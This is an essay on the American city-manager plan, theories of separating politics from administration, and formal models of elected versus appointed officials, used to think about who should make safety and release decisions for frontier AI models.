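# Expert Administration and Democratic Accountability: The City-Manager Plan and Decisions on AI Safety

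## How the city-manager plan works, and why it bears on AI safety decisions

Some public decisions require knowledge that most voters and most elected officials lack. Governments have often given such decisions to officials chosen for their training and protected from direct electoral pressure, an arrangement called expert administration. This leaves the old problem of how the public can still control decisions that require expertise.

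In the early twentieth century, American cities developed one way to keep expert administrators accountable to voters. Under council-manager government, or the manager plan, an elected council hires a professional manager to run the administration and can dismiss that manager. *Beyond Stereotypes* (Carter 2010) reports that 3,520 of the 7,194 municipalities with more than 2,500 residents had this form of government in 2008. Advanced AI now raises the same problem of accountability, because it takes specialists to judge whether a new system is safe enough to release.

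Accountability here means that a decision-maker must give reasons to someone who can impose a consequence, such as dismissal or reversal. Public control means that voters can change the decision, directly or through people they elect. One can exist without the other. If a judge can overturn a building inspector's rulings, the inspector is accountable to the judge, even if voters cannot change those rulings. Similarly, a council may hold its manager strictly to account even though a large part of the city has no representative on the council.

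### Wards and machines around 1890

In large American cities in 1890, voters commonly elected council members by ward and a mayor separately. In many cities, a political machine held the real power. A machine is a party organisation that stays in power by exchanging jobs, contracts and favours for votes. Anzia (2011), in *Partisan Power Play*, cites political scientist Steven Erie's count that centralised machines controlled ten of the country's twenty largest cities in 1890. Party leaders in other cities also routinely rewarded loyal supporters with city work.

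The political machines met a need. In *A Century of Municipal Reform in the United States*, Wheeland, Palus and Wood (2014) describe how industry, migration from the countryside and immigration made cities grow faster than their governments could cope with. People wanted paved streets, clean water and sewers. Carter writes that ward bosses supplied these as favours and gave their own constituents the best treatment. Reformers seldom gave the bosses credit for being responsive to that part of the public.

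Reformers saw corruption, padded payrolls and untrained officials. The charge of waste is plausible, but Carter's evidence for it is weak. In a comparison from 1960, New York and Chicago spent nearly twice as much per head on common functions as San Antonio and Phoenix, which had city managers. But the four cities also differed in age, size and climate, and the comparison cannot establish what political machines cost seventy years earlier. Reformers also objected that national party loyalty decided local questions. "We cannot have Democratic pavements, Republican water-works, or National Greenback-Labor parks," the New York Times complained, in a line Anzia quotes.

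Cities had already tried stronger mayors and supervision by state legislatures, with little success. Twenty-nine reform organisations met in Philadelphia in January 1894 to combine their efforts, and the National Municipal League grew out of that meeting.

### From Galveston to Dayton

The first form to spread widely was commission government, in which voters elect a small board citywide and each member heads a department. It began in Galveston, Texas, after a hurricane wrecked the city in September 1900. The following April, the state gave Galveston a new charter that replaced its mayor and aldermen with a board of five. One commissioner supervised police and fire, another the streets, another water and sewerage, and another finance, while the fifth presided (City of Galveston, 1902). Together, the five also passed the city's laws.

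Under Galveston's charter, the governor appointed three of the five members of the 1901 board, including the president, and the city's voters chose the other two. Teaford, in *Commission Government*, nevertheless describes the board as elected. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1916) later attributed the appointed majority to popular distrust of "men elected by voters of the city".

A man whom the city had fined $25 under a sanitary ordinance soon challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that a board with an appointed majority had no lawful power to pass ordinances. Henderson (1903), in *Ex parte Lewis*, found strong support for that position in earlier cases: American towns had chosen their own officers since time immemorial, and a state could not take that choice away just because its constitution did not mention the right. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the charter in a separate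 case. But a revised charter of March 1903, also printed by the City of Galveston, let the voters elect a mayor and all four commissioners.

By the end of 1914, according to Teaford, 383 cities had adopted the commission plan. Its admirers were slow to see that winning an election did not mean someone could run a waterworks, and that with four or five department heads of equal rank, nobody directed the city government as a whole. Supporters often compared the commission to a company's board of directors. Richard S. Childs, a young New York businessman who campaigned for shorter ballots, replied, as Carter quotes him, that "there would have to be a manager put under that board".

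*Selected Articles on the City Manager Plan of Government* (Mabie, 1918), a handbook for debaters, describes how the small city of Staunton, Virginia, came to hire a general manager. The state constitution barred Staunton from adopting a commission, so in 1908 its council created the post by ordinance. The manager took over streets, parks, lighting, water and purchasing, while the mayor kept police and fire and council committees kept schools and finance. The council chose Charles Ashburner, a civil engineer and railroad man. An admiring report in the Los Angeles Tribune credited him with 48,000 feet of pavement in three years, against about 3,000 under the old system, but did not give the cost.

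Childs combined Staunton's hired manager with Galveston's small elected board in a proposal for Lockport, New York, which the state legislature rejected in 1911. Sumter, South Carolina, voted three to one for the plan in June 1912 and the next year became the first city to put all of it into effect. Dayton, Ohio, made the plan famous. After a flood in 1913 and a campaign in which the local chamber of commerce was prominent, Dayton adopted a manager charter that August, and it took effect on 1 January 1914. The city paid its commissioners $1,200 a year and its manager, Henry Waite, $12,500.

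The National Municipal League, now the National Civic League, soon gave the plan its standard text. The *Model City Charter* (2017), a later version in the same series, dates the League's first proposal of the manager structure to its 1915 model. Childs sat on the committee that drafted the 1915 model. Historians often group the commission and manager plans as reform-style government, as opposed to a separately elected mayor with a council.

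As cities adopted the new charters, reformers also created a different kind of expert body, the research bureau. The New York Bureau of Municipal Research, founded in 1907 with money from private donors, sent investigators into city departments to examine accounts, payrolls and contracts, and then published what they found. An early inquiry into the Manhattan borough president's office helped lead the governor to remove him. The bureau had no power to give orders, so its influence depended on publicity and on officials willing to adopt its methods, such as detailed budgets and standard accounts. Dayton's own bureau campaigned for the manager charter. Voters could ignore such a bureau's advice, or elect people who would, but they could not replace its staff, as its donors could.

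### Who elects, hires, instructs and dismisses whom

The forms differ most clearly in the path from a voter's complaint to the person who can fix the problem.

| | Strong mayor | Commission government | Manager plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters elect | A mayor and, separately, a council | A small board | A council |
| Department heads | The mayor appoints them | Board members do the job themselves | The manager appoints them |
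| Instructions come from | The mayor, within laws and budgets the council passes | The board, by majority vote | The council as a body, through the manager |
| Chief executive's job depends on | The next mayoral election | No single chief executive | A council majority, normally at any time |

Suppose a resident's street floods whenever it rains. In a city with a strong mayor, the resident can blame the mayor, who appoints the head of public works, directs the department and may be able to veto council legislation. If the mayor does nothing, the resident can vote for someone else. The council can use the budget to press the mayor to act, but it ordinarily cannot dismiss the mayor over a problem like this. The mayor and council both answer to the voters, and each can blame the other for the flooding.

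Under the manager plan, residents vote only for council members, and the council appoints the manager. The National Civic League's *Model City Charter*, now in its ninth edition, requires a majority of the whole council for the appointment and a choice based on education and experience alone. The manager may come from another state. The mayor, where there is one, usually presides over the council and does not run departments. The council sets policy by passing ordinances and a budget, and the manager carries these out, appointing and removing the department heads. The manager attends council meetings and may speak but not vote.

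A council member may not phone the head of public works and order a new drain. The League's text of March 1916, which Mabie reprints, made such interference a misdemeanour punishable by a fine, imprisonment or loss of office. Members could ask staff questions, but orders had to go through the manager. The rule stopped ward politicians from trading favours this way, but it also meant that a member with an honest grievance from residents of a neglected street had to persuade colleagues or the manager.

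The council keeps the manager in check through its power to dismiss. A manager serves for an indefinite term, which three votes on a council of five can end. Carter reports that the ICMA, the professional association for managers, recognises a council-manager government only if a council majority can terminate the manager at any time. Childs had wanted this arrangement, writing that the manager "must be strictly the servant of the council, with no independence."

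Under the National Civic League's current text, to remove a manager who refuses to resign, the council passes a resolution that states its reasons and may suspend the manager. The manager then has fifteen days to reply in writing and can request a public hearing, after which a majority of the full council may vote for removal. The council must give its reasons publicly, but it doesn't have to prove misconduct. Employment contracts may add severance pay, which makes a dismissal more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

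Dayton's charter went further and let voters recall the manager directly, after a petition by 25% of registered voters. The drafters meant this as a safeguard for a city nervous about so new an office. Childs thought it was a mistake, because a council could point to the recall and keep an unsatisfactory manager, claiming that the people approved, or let the manager take the blame for the council's own policies. Lent Upson, of Dayton's research bureau, came to the same view after a year's experience, in an article that Mabie also reprints. Their objection is stronger where voters can see which decisions were the council's than where the manager shapes policy in practice, and the modern model charter explicitly gives managers a role in developing policy. How far administration can be separated from politics is itself disputed.

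Opponents in 1918 argued that administrators would be several steps removed from the people they served, and that five businessmen could not represent every class in a city. Supporters answered that voters had more control over a single elected body with all the power than over many separately elected officers, because that body could not blame anyone else. The National Civic League still calls the council the plan's "fundamental democratic element". The supporters' argument is good in theory, but whether it holds in a given city depends on who can win a council seat.

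### The companion reforms

The new charters often came with other changes that the manager plan did not require, each of which alters what voters can do with their votes. Childs's definition allowed a council elected by wards, by proportional representation or, if voters filled no more than five seats at once, by the city as a whole. The 1916 model recommended districts for cities above 100,000 people. But Upson observed in 1915 that all the larger manager cities and most of the smaller ones had chosen a small board elected at large and without party labels. Comparisons between manager cities and others therefore have to separate the effect of the manager from the effect of the election rules.

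In an at-large election, all of a city's voters choose all of its council members, instead of each ward choosing its own. Suppose a city has five wards of 1,000 voters each, and 2,000 of those voters (40%) belong to a group that votes together. The group has 800 voters in each of two wards and 400 spread over the other three. Under ward elections, it wins two seats, each by 800 votes to 200, and loses three.

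Suppose instead that the whole city fills all five seats, and each voter can cast up to five votes, one per candidate. The group runs five candidates, who receive 2,000 votes each. The other 3,000 voters back five candidates of their own, who receive 3,000 votes each and win every seat. Even if the group backed only one candidate, that candidate would still lose with 2,000 votes. The group has gone from two seats to none, although no one has lost the right to vote.

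The result depends on the majority voting together. If its votes were spread evenly over ten candidates, each would receive 1,500 and the minority would win every seat. Small changes in the majority's unity can therefore greatly change the makeup of an at-large council. Proportional representation avoids this by giving 40% of the voters two of the five seats, wherever they live. Ashtabula, Ohio, combined it with a city manager in 1916, but few cities followed at the time.

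With two seats, the group could question the manager in public, see reports early and bargain with one more member for a majority, though it would need that third vote to dismiss the manager. With no seats, it has to rely on members whom other voters elected. A strong mayor is also elected citywide, and a 40% bloc cannot win that election alone, but a candidate for mayor has good reason to court it if the rest of the city is divided.

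Nonpartisan ballots removed party labels. In Dayton, a candidate needed a petition from 2% of registered voters to get on the first ballot, and the top candidates, two for each seat, went on to a second vote. A Citizens Research Council of Michigan survey of city governments, with figures up to 1929, found nonpartisan elections in 78% of the commission cities that replied. Removing party labels frees voters from the party ticket and helps independents run. It also takes away information that voters with little time could use, so a familiar name or a newspaper's endorsement counts for more.

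Separate election days for cities were among the first things reformers agreed on. Anzia writes that delegates at the League's 1894 meeting believed machines won city offices because their parties were popular nationally, and that a separate date would break this link. A separate date does let voters judge city candidates on city matters, but it also lowers turnout, which favours groups that can reliably bring supporters to the polls. A group with 5,000 dependable voters casts a quarter of the votes when 20,000 people turn out, and half when 10,000 do. An effective machine was such a group, so the reform could help the organisations it was meant to weaken.

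Finally, civil service rules required the city to fill most jobs by merit, usually judged by examination, and limited dismissals for political reasons. Voters could no longer expect jobs in return for support, and employees no longer had to campaign to keep theirs. The rules also restrained elected officials, since a new majority could change policy but could not replace the staff who would carry it out. The effect of the rules depended heavily on their wording. Upson complained that Dayton's charter let its examiner fill a post from anywhere on the list of qualified candidates, instead of from the top, which made it possible for ward politicians of modest ability to get jobs.

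### The decisions at issue in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A release decision is a developer's choice of whether and when to make a model available, and whether to offer it to the public or only to a few chosen organisations. A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that requires stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably prevent that use.

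Checking a model against that threshold takes biologists who know which steps in the work are hard, and engineers who know how to draw out abilities that ordinary questions would miss. They must also consider whether the model behaves differently when tested. Few legislators could do this, and few voters would have the time. Governments and companies therefore turn to technical bodies, which are organisations of specialists that test models, set standards or decide whether a model can be released.

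These specialists' expertise covers only part of the decision. Tests can help estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but how much risk people should bear for its benefits is not a technical question. Similarly, an engineer can price a sewer without knowing whether a city would rather have a park. It therefore matters who appoints and instructs the specialists, and who can overrule or dismiss them. The manager plan's main safeguard, dismissal, also works only after a decision has been made. A council that dislikes its manager's paving can dismiss the manager and have the street dug up, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot take the copies back.

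## The case for separating administration from politics, and the case against

The city-manager plan is based on the idea that a city can separate making policy from carrying it out. American scholars began defending that separation in the 1880s, partly as a cure for political machines. Anyone who wants specialists to rule on the safety of AI models relies on some version of the scholars' argument.

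### The reformers' argument

In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, then a young college teacher and later president, complained that Americans had spent a century arguing about who should hold power and had hardly studied how to use it well. He wanted government offices to run more like businesses, with trained staff who had passed examinations. Elected politicians would set the tasks but not hand out the jobs. Wilson drew the line between "general plans and special means", and expected officials to use their own judgement about the means. He compared self-government to running a household, which doesn't require cooking the dinner oneself but does require giving the cook a free hand with the fires and the ovens.

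Wilson wanted the public to keep the role of "authoritative critic". He thought public opinion was indispensable on the general direction of policy but "a clumsy nuisance" in the daily details. He also wanted a few department heads to hold power, instead of many officials, so that the public would know whom to criticise.

Goodnow, who taught administrative law at Columbia, sharpened the distinction in *Politics and Administration* (1900) by defining politics as expressing the will of the state and administration as executing it. He also had a democratic reason for keeping them apart. In the American states, most officials answered to the law and the courts, and had no superior who could direct them. A legislature that disliked their work could only write their duties in more detail. Lawmakers and officials still had to work together, and political parties made this possible by choosing both.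 That took a strong, permanent party organisation, which could then use its control of the offices to sway elections or block what voters had already decided. Goodnow wanted a few politically chosen chiefs to direct the administration, with party influence kept out of much of the work below them.

In *Short-Ballot Principles*, Richard Childs (1911) argued that voters should fill only those offices important enough to attract and deserve public scrutiny, and very few of them at a time. He wanted the elected officials to appoint everyone else.

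Together, these texts give the following argument:

1. The public, through the people it elects, decides what government should aim at.
2. Finding the means to those aims is a skill, and using it doesn't involve choosing the aims.
3. Officials acquire this skill through training, and use it well only if they don't lose their jobs whenever power changes hands.
4. Voters control a few visible officials better than many obscure ones.

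So voters should elect a small body to make policy, and that body should appoint trained administrators and leave the means to them.

Wilson's essay probably did little to spread the manager plan. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, finds no scholarly reference to the essay before 1926, when many cities already had managers. Some later scholars deny that Wilson and Goodnow wanted to separate politics from administration in practice, rather than just distinguish them in theory. Overeem's close reading makes that hard to believe. Both men wanted to keep party politics out of government offices, though they knew that no department's work is purely political or purely administrative.

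### Whether fewer elections give voters more control

Childs's best evidence concerns the long ballot. Ohio voters filled 47 offices in one day. A Cleveland reformer who had spent weeks investigating the candidates forgot to bring notes to the polls and later found several mistakes in his ballot. Philadelphia voters elected a "Clarence Boyd" to one of 1,170 election inspector posts, and people discovered only later that Boyd did not exist. Childs also noticed that a party's candidates for city clerk and treasurer tended to win or lose by almost the same margin, which would be odd if voters were judging each candidate separately.

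Although a campaigner picked these examples, the matching margins are hard to dismiss. Some voters may have had good reasons to prefer one party for every office, but few can have weighed the candidates for clerk individually.

Appointing officials such as the clerk, instead of electing them, doesn't necessarily give voters more control. The short ballot lets voters see more clearly what a few officials are doing, but it makes it harder to punish a particular failure. A voter with one vote for the council has to use it to judge sewers, taxes, police and the manager all at once. If the sewers are bad and everything else is tolerable, the voter may well re-elect the council, and nobody is held responsible for the sewers. An elected sewer commissioner could be voted out for them.

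Childs saw another limit in the size of the electorate. A candidate for citywide office in New York had to reach 600,000 voters and could spend $100,000 without making much impression, so only a political machine or a millionaire could compete. Childs wanted districts small enough for a newcomer to organise a campaign at short notice, and he defended wards, which worked well in British cities. In large cities, the at-large elections that came with the manager plan went against this advice. Childs also insisted that "if it doesn't 'democ,' it isn't democracy" and that any plan should be judged by its results.

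### Training and job security

When New York State considered enlarging the Erie Canal for $101 million, the voters approved the spending in a referendum and the governor appointed the engineer. Childs thought this was the right division of labour, because millions of people could have a useful opinion on whether the canal was worth the money, but only a few could investigate an engineer properly.

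An engineer can point to a finished bridge, but Childs admitted that a good administrator has less to show, and that only people who work nearby can judge one fairly. A council hiring a manager from another state therefore has to rely heavily on reputation, much of which comes from other managers.

Job security causes more trouble for the argument. Wilson knew many thoughtful people feared that permanent officials would become a class out of sympathy with the public. He answered that officials would keep their posts only during good behaviour, which he defined as "steady, hearty allegiance to the policy of the government they serve". But if elected politicians judge that allegiance, they can use the test to remove officials they dislike, and if someone else judges it, officials are protected even from the voters' representatives. Overeem finds this tension throughout the reform movement,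 which wanted administration to be separate from politics so that it would be efficient, and subordinate to politics so that it would be responsible.

The manager plan handles the problem by giving most of the staff job security and the manager none. This is a sensible compromise, but a manager whom three council members can dismiss has a strong reason to keep those three happy, and the reformers wanted to free experts from that kind of pressure.

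### Where to lay the sewers first

The weakest premise in the case for separation is that officials can choose the means without choosing the ends. Suppose a council votes $100,000 for sewers and tells its manager to spend the money as efficiently as possible. The money will cover only one of the three districts the city engineer has to consider.

| | Hillside | River flats | Northern edge |
|---|---|---|---|
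| Cost of the sewer | $60,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Houses connected | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| Cost per house | $100 | $200 | $500 |
| Typhoid cases prevented each year | 6 | 30 | 1 |
| Rise in taxable land value | $100,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |

Hillside offers the cheapest connections, the flats would gain the most in health, and the northern edge would add the most taxable land. The engineer can supply every figure in the table, but can't tell which district is the most efficient choice until someone says what the sewers are for. If the council hasn't said, the engineer decides, and even an honest engineer with no party loyalties would then be deciding whether people in the flats go on catching typhoid.

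A defender of the reformers could fairly reply that the council should have told the engineer to prevent as much sickness as possible. The flats would then come first, and the engineer would be choosing only the means. But the engineer would still face similar choices in the details, such as whether to prefer a small, certain gain in health on Hillside to a larger but doubtful one in the flats, or where to put the outfall and who will live beside it. The council could not settle every such question in advance without doing the engineer's job.

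The council can instead ask for the options and vote on them. That works if the engineer recognises and reports that there is a choice to make, and if someone on the council cares about the flats. In a city that elects its council at large, there may be no member who would raise the matter on behalf of the flats.

Wilson and Goodnow saw part of this difficulty. Goodnow wrote that executives usually express the state's will "in its details" as well as carrying it out. Wilson adopted the jurist Johann Bluntschli's idea that politics deals with large and general matters and administration with small and particular ones. But the order of the sewers may matter greatly to a family in the flats even if it is a small matter to the city. Overeem notes that Wilson, in lectures a few years after the essay, described administration as an indirect source of law.

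Childs describes a city under commission government where voters had elected a trade unionist as commissioner, a job that also required him to run the department of parks and public property. He opposed an ordinance to clear push-carts off the streets, because factory workers bought cheap coffee and fruit from them at noon. But he administered the department badly and lost the next election to a businessman, and the workers lost their only representative on the commission. Childs concluded that the city should have split the job, electing someone to represent the workers and appointing someone to run the parks. That would have kept the workers' representative in office. It would not have helped if the appointed official had treated the carts as a routine street-cleaning matter and cleared them away without asking the commission.

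By the middle of the century, many scholars of administration had abandoned the idea of neutral administration. *Expert Leadership and Democratic Administration* (1950) dismisses it as resting on "gigantic fictions of clear directives working upon automatons". Wilson had argued that a democracy could safely copy the methods of Prussian officials, just as one can learn from a murderer how to sharpen a knife. In 1947 the political scientist Robert Dahl countered this way of thinking by noting that the Nazi camps at Belsen and Dachau were also efficient by one scale of values. During Wilson's own presidency, his administration segregated federal offices and pushed out Black employees in the name of efficiency.

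Even after these objections, administration and politics still differ in degree. A council gains little by voting on the diameter of a sewer pipe, which seldom changes who benefits, but the order in which districts get their sewers always does. In AI safety, designing a laboratory test is usually more like choosing the pipe's diameter, and setting the level of acceptable risk is usually more like deciding which districts get sewers first.

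### What experts can know without the public

The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted the public could do even the part Wilson had left to it. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that citizens respond to simplified pictures of events they have never seen, and that newspapers can't correct those pictures well enough for people to govern by them. He proposed bureaus of experts who would supply facts to decision-makers but take no part in the decisions, much as the New York Bureau of Municipal Research was trying to do for cities. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he reduced the voters' task to supporting or opposing those in power when something had plainly gone wrong.

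The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts who lose touch with the people they serve lose information they need for their work. An engineer's map, for example, may show a drain without showing that it backs up into cellars every March. Dewey therefore valued elections less for the count than for the discussion beforehand, which brings such problems to light.

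Dewey's point applies best to harms that people can feel. A family cannot taste typhoid in its well water and may think the water is good until someone falls ill. In such cases, experts know of the danger before the public has any harm to report. Many of the dangers that specialists look for in AI models are of this kind, since the aim is to find them before anyone suffers. The public can still say how much it would give up to avoid such a danger, which technical tests cannot determine.

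### Friedrich and Finer on what keeps officials responsible

If officials can't avoid making some policy, separating politics from administration, as the reformers proposed, is not enough to keep them responsible. The political scientists Carl Friedrich, at Harvard, and Herman Finer, who was British, argued in 1940 and 1941 about what would keep officials responsible.

Friedrich argued that making policy and carrying it out are one continuous process. Legislators can't foresee most of the problems officials will meet, and often can't tell a sound technical decision from a poor one, though fellow specialists can. Friedrich held that a responsible official answers to the existing state of knowledge, as other experts judge it, and to popular feeling. If an engineer laid a sewer uphill, other engineers would object long before a council member understood the problem.

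Finer replied that Friedrich had confused two meanings of responsibility. An official can be answerable to someone with the power to correct or dismiss them, or can feel a sense of duty. A sense of duty is welcome, but Finer thought it no substitute for outside correction, because officials who are sure they know what is good for people may go beyond what the law allows. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible. He granted that legislatures often did this badly, and wanted to improve them.

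Each of them was right about a different kind of error. Other engineers will object to a pipe that is too narrow, but they have no professional reason to object if Hillside gets its sewer before the flats. That objection is likely to come only from someone who speaks for the flats. A profession that can expel its members has some of the corrective power Finer demanded, though voters take no part in using it.

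Events in Germany had already tested Friedrich's confidence in officials. Turner and Mazur (2025), in *Response*, recall that Friedrich had predicted that Germany's highly trained civil servants would resist National Socialism, and later had to admit that they had not. This is strong evidence that training and professional pride are not enough. But it doesn't vindicate Finer, because by the middle of 1933 Germany had no freely elected body left to correct its officials, and a civil service that simply obeyed its political masters would have served the Nazis just as well.

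### Two histories of the reformers' idea

Historians still disagree about whether the reformers had a democratic theory of expertise. Postell (2021), in *The Ambiguity of Expertise in the Administrative State*, argues that the reformers "never fully reconciled" their belief that experts need protection from politics with their belief that the people should rule. In Postell's account, this explains why scholars dropped the separation of politics from administration soon after the modern administrative state took shape.

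Novak (2019), by contrast, argues in *The Progressive Idea of Democratic Administration* that the purpose of American administration changed around 1900 as part of the growth of mass democracy. Administration itself was much older. About 60% of the laws of colonial Virginia dealt with practical social and economic business, and early towns had road surveyors and tax collectors. But older government had worked through local favours, fees and privileges, and treated different people differently. According to Novak, the new agencies were meant to serve general needs, such as public health, on the same terms for everyone.

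The disagreement is partly about the word "democratic". Postell asks who controls the experts, while Novak's account gives more weight to whom they serve. A waterworks that pipes clean water to every house is more democratic in Novak's sense than one that serves the boss's friends first, even if nobody can vote out its chief engineer. But people will dispute whether officials really serve everyone, and then it matters who can overrule them. Postell is right on that question, and Wilson's own definition of good behaviour shows the gap.

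### A modern defence and the modern objections

The philosopher Joseph Heath's *The Machinery of Government* (2020) is probably the strongest recent defence of independent officials. Heath accepts that officials have to fill gaps in the law, but argues that they should do so using principles that citizens with very different values can all accept, rather than their private moral views or guesses about what the people want. Efficiency is chief among these principles. In the strict sense, a change is efficient if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). No one has a reason to object to such a change, so an official who seeks one isn't taking sides.

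The principle of separating administration from politics rules out paying twice as much for the same pipe, and it gives officials a reason to refuse when a politician asks them to favour a friend. But it doesn't determine which of three districts should get the first sewer. Whichever district the engineer picks, the people in the other two would have been better off with a different choice.

Heath also defends cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses in money, as a neutral way to handle such conflicts. In the sewer example, an analyst could count the rise in land value as one benefit and put a separate price on health. Let V be the value, in dollars, of preventing one typhoid case a year for the life of the sewer. The net benefit is then:

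- Hillside: $40,000 + 6V
- River flats: 30V − $50,000
- Northern edge: $350,000 + V

The flats come out ahead when 29V is more than $400,000, or when V is above about $13,800. Below that figure the northern edge is the best choice, and Hillside is never the best at any value of V. The method makes the judgement visible, which is a considerable advantage over leaving it in the engineer's head. Officials could take V from what people pay to avoid illness, as economists often do, but poor families in the flats can pay less than landowners at the edge. Someone still has to decide whether having less money should count against those families.

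Even a perfect analysis wouldn't settle who has the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to command them. A doctor who knows which treatment is best for a patient still has no right to impose it. Estlund added that any test for picking the wise would probably favour some social groups over others, and that the people it left out could reasonably suspect those it picked of biases that nobody had yet identified. That suspicion seems fair when councils are full of businessmen, but it has less force against an engineer whom an elected council can overrule, because the engineer is then only advising.

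Turner and Mazur deny that the council's command reaches the engineer unchanged. They borrow the jurist Hans Kelsen's idea of metamorphosis, in which votes turn into seats, seats into laws, laws into court rulings and administrative rules, and rules into what an official does on a given day. The people who act at each step have their own interests and some discretion, so they "always transform the aims of the principals", the people on whose behalf they act. Inspectors and courts can watch them, but also have discretion of their own. On this view, a theory like Heath's mainly gives officials a respectable way to describe choices they would have made anyway. As one example, Turner and Mazur cite American states that require a licence to braid hair, nominally for safety. They suspect that such rules mostly serve people already in the trade.

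This is the most serious objection to the reformers' argument, because it holds even if every official is competent and the council's instructions are clear. But a theory can be convenient for officials and still be true. Elected politicians are also agents who alter what voters asked for, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a council member's discretion to an engineer's. It does give an important reason for someone outside to be able to see and reverse what officials have done.

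Turner and Mazur treat intelligence agencies as an exemplary case because these agencies need wide discretion and secrecy, and can use either for their own purposes. A body that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would have a similar problem. It could not publish its most important findings without increasing the danger, so the public, Wilson's authoritative critic, would have to judge its work without seeing those findings.

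## Formal models of when unelected officials should decide

Friedrich and Finer argued about how to keep officials responsible. Economists have since asked when voters do better by leaving a decision to someone they can't vote out. They build formal models by writing down what voters and officials want and know, then working out how each would behave. Such a model can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not whether real officials fit them.

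### The politician and the judge

In 2004 the economists Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, compared leaving a public decision to the voters, to an elected official, or to an official the voters can't remove. They call the unelected official a judge, but most of their results also apply to appointed bureaucrats whose jobs don't depend on what they decide.

The model has two periods, with one decision in each. Each decision is between two actions, and the right one is the action all the voters would choose if they knew enough. The voters know only which action is more likely to be right, and this is called the popular action. Let p be the probability that the popular action is right. It is at least one half, and it tends to be lower for technical questions than for familiar ones.

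Officials know which action is right. With probability q, an official shares the public's aims and prefers that action; otherwise, the official prefers the wrong one. Voters can't tell which type an official is. All officials also like being in office. The model has two periods, and elected officials face an election between them. Nobody faces an election after the second period, so in that period every official takes the action they prefer.

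An official panders by choosing an action because it is popular rather than because it is right. Maskin and Tirole show that if officials would rather keep their jobs than get their way once, and voters won't learn before the election whether the first decision was right, every elected official takes the popular action in that first decision. Even an official who shares the public's aims and knows that the popular action is wrong will take it. Voters have a reason to distrust anyone who rejects the popular action, because it is usually right, so officials with the wrong aims are more likely to reject it.

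The expected number of right decisions over the two periods is:

- 2p if the public votes directly
- p + q with an elected official, who panders first and then acts freely
- 2q with an unelected official

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the direct vote yields 1.2, the elected official 1.4 and the unelected official 1.6. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the order reverses and the direct vote does best. The elected official is always halfway between the other two, so it is never the best choice in this case.

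Here q measures an official's aims, not skill. Every official in the model knows the right answer, yet one with a q of 0.5 does no better than a coin toss. Expert knowledge alone therefore doesn't justify taking a decision away from voters. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson use the title term for the wider problem of rational but poorly informed voters rewarding officials for acting badly.

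### When voters find out in time

Elections work much better if voters learn the result of the first decision before they vote. Let f be the chance that they do, and let r be the value of keeping office relative to getting one's way once. Suppose voters re-elect an official unless they learn that the official chose wrongly. An official with the wrong aims gains 1 by choosing wrongly, but has a chance f of losing r. If r times f is more than 1, even this official makes the right choice, so the first decision is always right and the expected total is 1 + q, or 1.8 in the first example.

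For example, if r is 4, f has to be above a quarter. But pandering can persist until f reaches three-eighths, because voters who expect pandering will keep punishing unpopular choices whenever they hear no news. Between those two values, either pattern is possible.

Elections also do some good when officials care less about keeping their jobs. If r is below 1, officials do what they prefer, and voters replace those who took the unpopular action. This removes some officials with the wrong aims, but in the first example voters would dismiss 44% of officials, and nearly three-quarters of those dismissed would have shared the public's aims. The expected total is q[1 + q + 2p(1 − q)], or about 1.63, barely better than the unelected official's 1.6.

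| Expected right decisions out of two | p = 0.6, q = 0.8 | p = 0.8, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Unelected official | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Elected official, strong wish for office, no news | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Elected official, weak wish for office, no news | 1.63 | 1.34 |
| Elected official, strong wish for office, voters likely to find out | 1.80 | 1.60 |

Maskin and Tirole draw two conclusions that conflict in the case of AI. They recommend unelected officials for technical decisions whose results take a long time to appear. One reason is that an official who plans to pander has little reason to put effort into an investigation that might only show that the popular action is wrong. But they recommend elected officials for the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. Officials care more about getting these right, or at least about getting their way, so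 r falls and they are less likely to pander.

The decision to release a powerful AI model may be technical and extremely important, and its results may be slow to appear. In the first example, an elected official makes about 0.03 more right decisions than an unelected one if they don't pander, and 0.2 fewer if they do. One would therefore have to be about 86% sure that the official wouldn't pander to prefer electing them. This favours the unelected official, but only if q is 0.8.

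A city manager doesn't quite fit any of these roles, because voters can't remove a manager but the council can. Maskin and Tirole leave out supervisors like the council to keep the model simple. Vlaicu and Whalley studied this arrangement in a related model, which they tested on police staffing in cities.

### Which tasks suit appointed officials

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini studied officials' effort instead of their aims. In their model, a policy's result depends on the official's ability and effort and on luck. The public sees only the result. Politicians want a result good enough to get them re-elected, and gain nothing from a better one. Senior bureaucrats want their peers and future employers to think they are capable, so every improvement in the result helps them.

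When ability varies widely, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so bureaucrats work harder to produce one. Politicians work less hard because the result depends more on their own talent, which they can't change and don't yet know, so extra effort is less likely to decide the election.

Let s be the standard deviation of ability, a measure of how widely it varies, and let the standard deviation of luck be 1. If both kinds of official value their prize equally, the reward for a little more effort is s²/(s² + 1) for the bureaucrat and about 0.4/√(s² + 1) for the politician. When s is 0.5, these rewards are 0.20 and 0.36, so the politician works harder. When s is 2, they are 0.80 and 0.18, so the bureaucrat works harder. The value of s at which the two rewards are equal depends on how much each prize is worth.

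This is an argument for giving bureaucrats difficult technical work, such as managing public debt. It doesn't extend to all work the public finds hard to judge, because both elected and unelected officials do worse when luck has more effect on the results. Bureaucrats have an advantage in such work if their peers can judge it better than voters can, as Friedrich believed.

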